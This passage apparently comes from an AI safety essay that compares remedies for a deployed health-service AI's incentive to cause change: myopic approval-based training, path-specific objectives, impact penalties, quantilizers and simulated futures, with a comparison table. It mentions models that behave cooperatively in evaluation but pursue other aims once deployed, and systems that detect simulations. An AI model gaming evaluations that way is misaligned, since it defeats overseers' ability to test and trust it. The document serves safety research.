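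A simulation made before deployment can also omit what the system will invent. Suppose the system develops a cheap home test in its sixth year that makes most hospital visits unnecessary. The simulation would include this test only if its designers had already thought of it. They could let a copy of the system invent things inside the simulation, but the simulator would have to predict whether each invention works and how millions of people would react to it, using data from a world that never had it. Developers could repeat the simulations as inventions appear, but this again works only if the inventions come slowly enough.

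A capable system may also notice that it is in a simulation. Trivedi and colleagues mention models that appear cooperative during evaluation but pursue other aims once deployed. Good behaviour in many simulated futures, however well the designers had chosen them, would be weak evidence of how such a system would behave in the real world.

### Which remedies work together?

No remedy here deals fully with both unfamiliar conditions and the gain from causing change:

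| Remedy | Does it help in unfamiliar conditions? | Does it remove the gain from causing change? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted training with approval | No | Yes, across steps, if approval ignores results |
| Path-specific objectives | No | Yes, for the effects that designers choose |
| Impact penalties | They make such conditions rarer | Partly, by making change costly |
| Quantilizers | They make such conditions rarer | Partly, by avoiding extreme plans |
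| Slower pace with retraining | Yes, if the standard is sound | No |
| Simulated futures and dynamic evaluation | Yes, for futures like those simulated | No, but they may expose it |

Short-sighted training and simulated futures each make up for weaknesses in the other, but developers would have to combine them carefully. If they let the system play out a plan in a simulation and rewarded it for the result, they would bring back the credit for later rewards that short-sighted training removes. *MONA* ranks this among the least safe ways to construct approval, though the system would gain nothing by exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks. A safer combination would use simulations to supply unfamiliar situations and have overseers judge each step without seeing how the episode ends.

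Designers could combine a path-specific objective with an impact penalty that covers only the delicate part of the world, here the ministry. The objective would remove the system's gain from weakening the ministry, and the penalty would discourage accidental damage to it. Because the penalty would not apply to medicine, it would not block a cure unless the cure affected the ministry. But designers would still need a baseline for measuring effects on the ministry, and they might have left something equally important out of the penalty.

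Slowing the pace of change supports every other remedy, since it gives developers time to update their simulations and overseers time to understand what they are approving. It doesn't remove any incentive the system has to cause change, and retraining the system on its own results could strengthen that incentive, so developers also need a remedy that acts on the incentive directly.

All these combinations need people who can judge the system's work without relying on it, whether they are approving its steps, setting the standard for retraining or checking what a simulation has left out. A group of independent statisticians would cost little compared with a health service. But if the system went ten years without a serious error, a minister would find the expense hard to defend, so a government would do better to guarantee the group's funding in the law that first puts the system into use.
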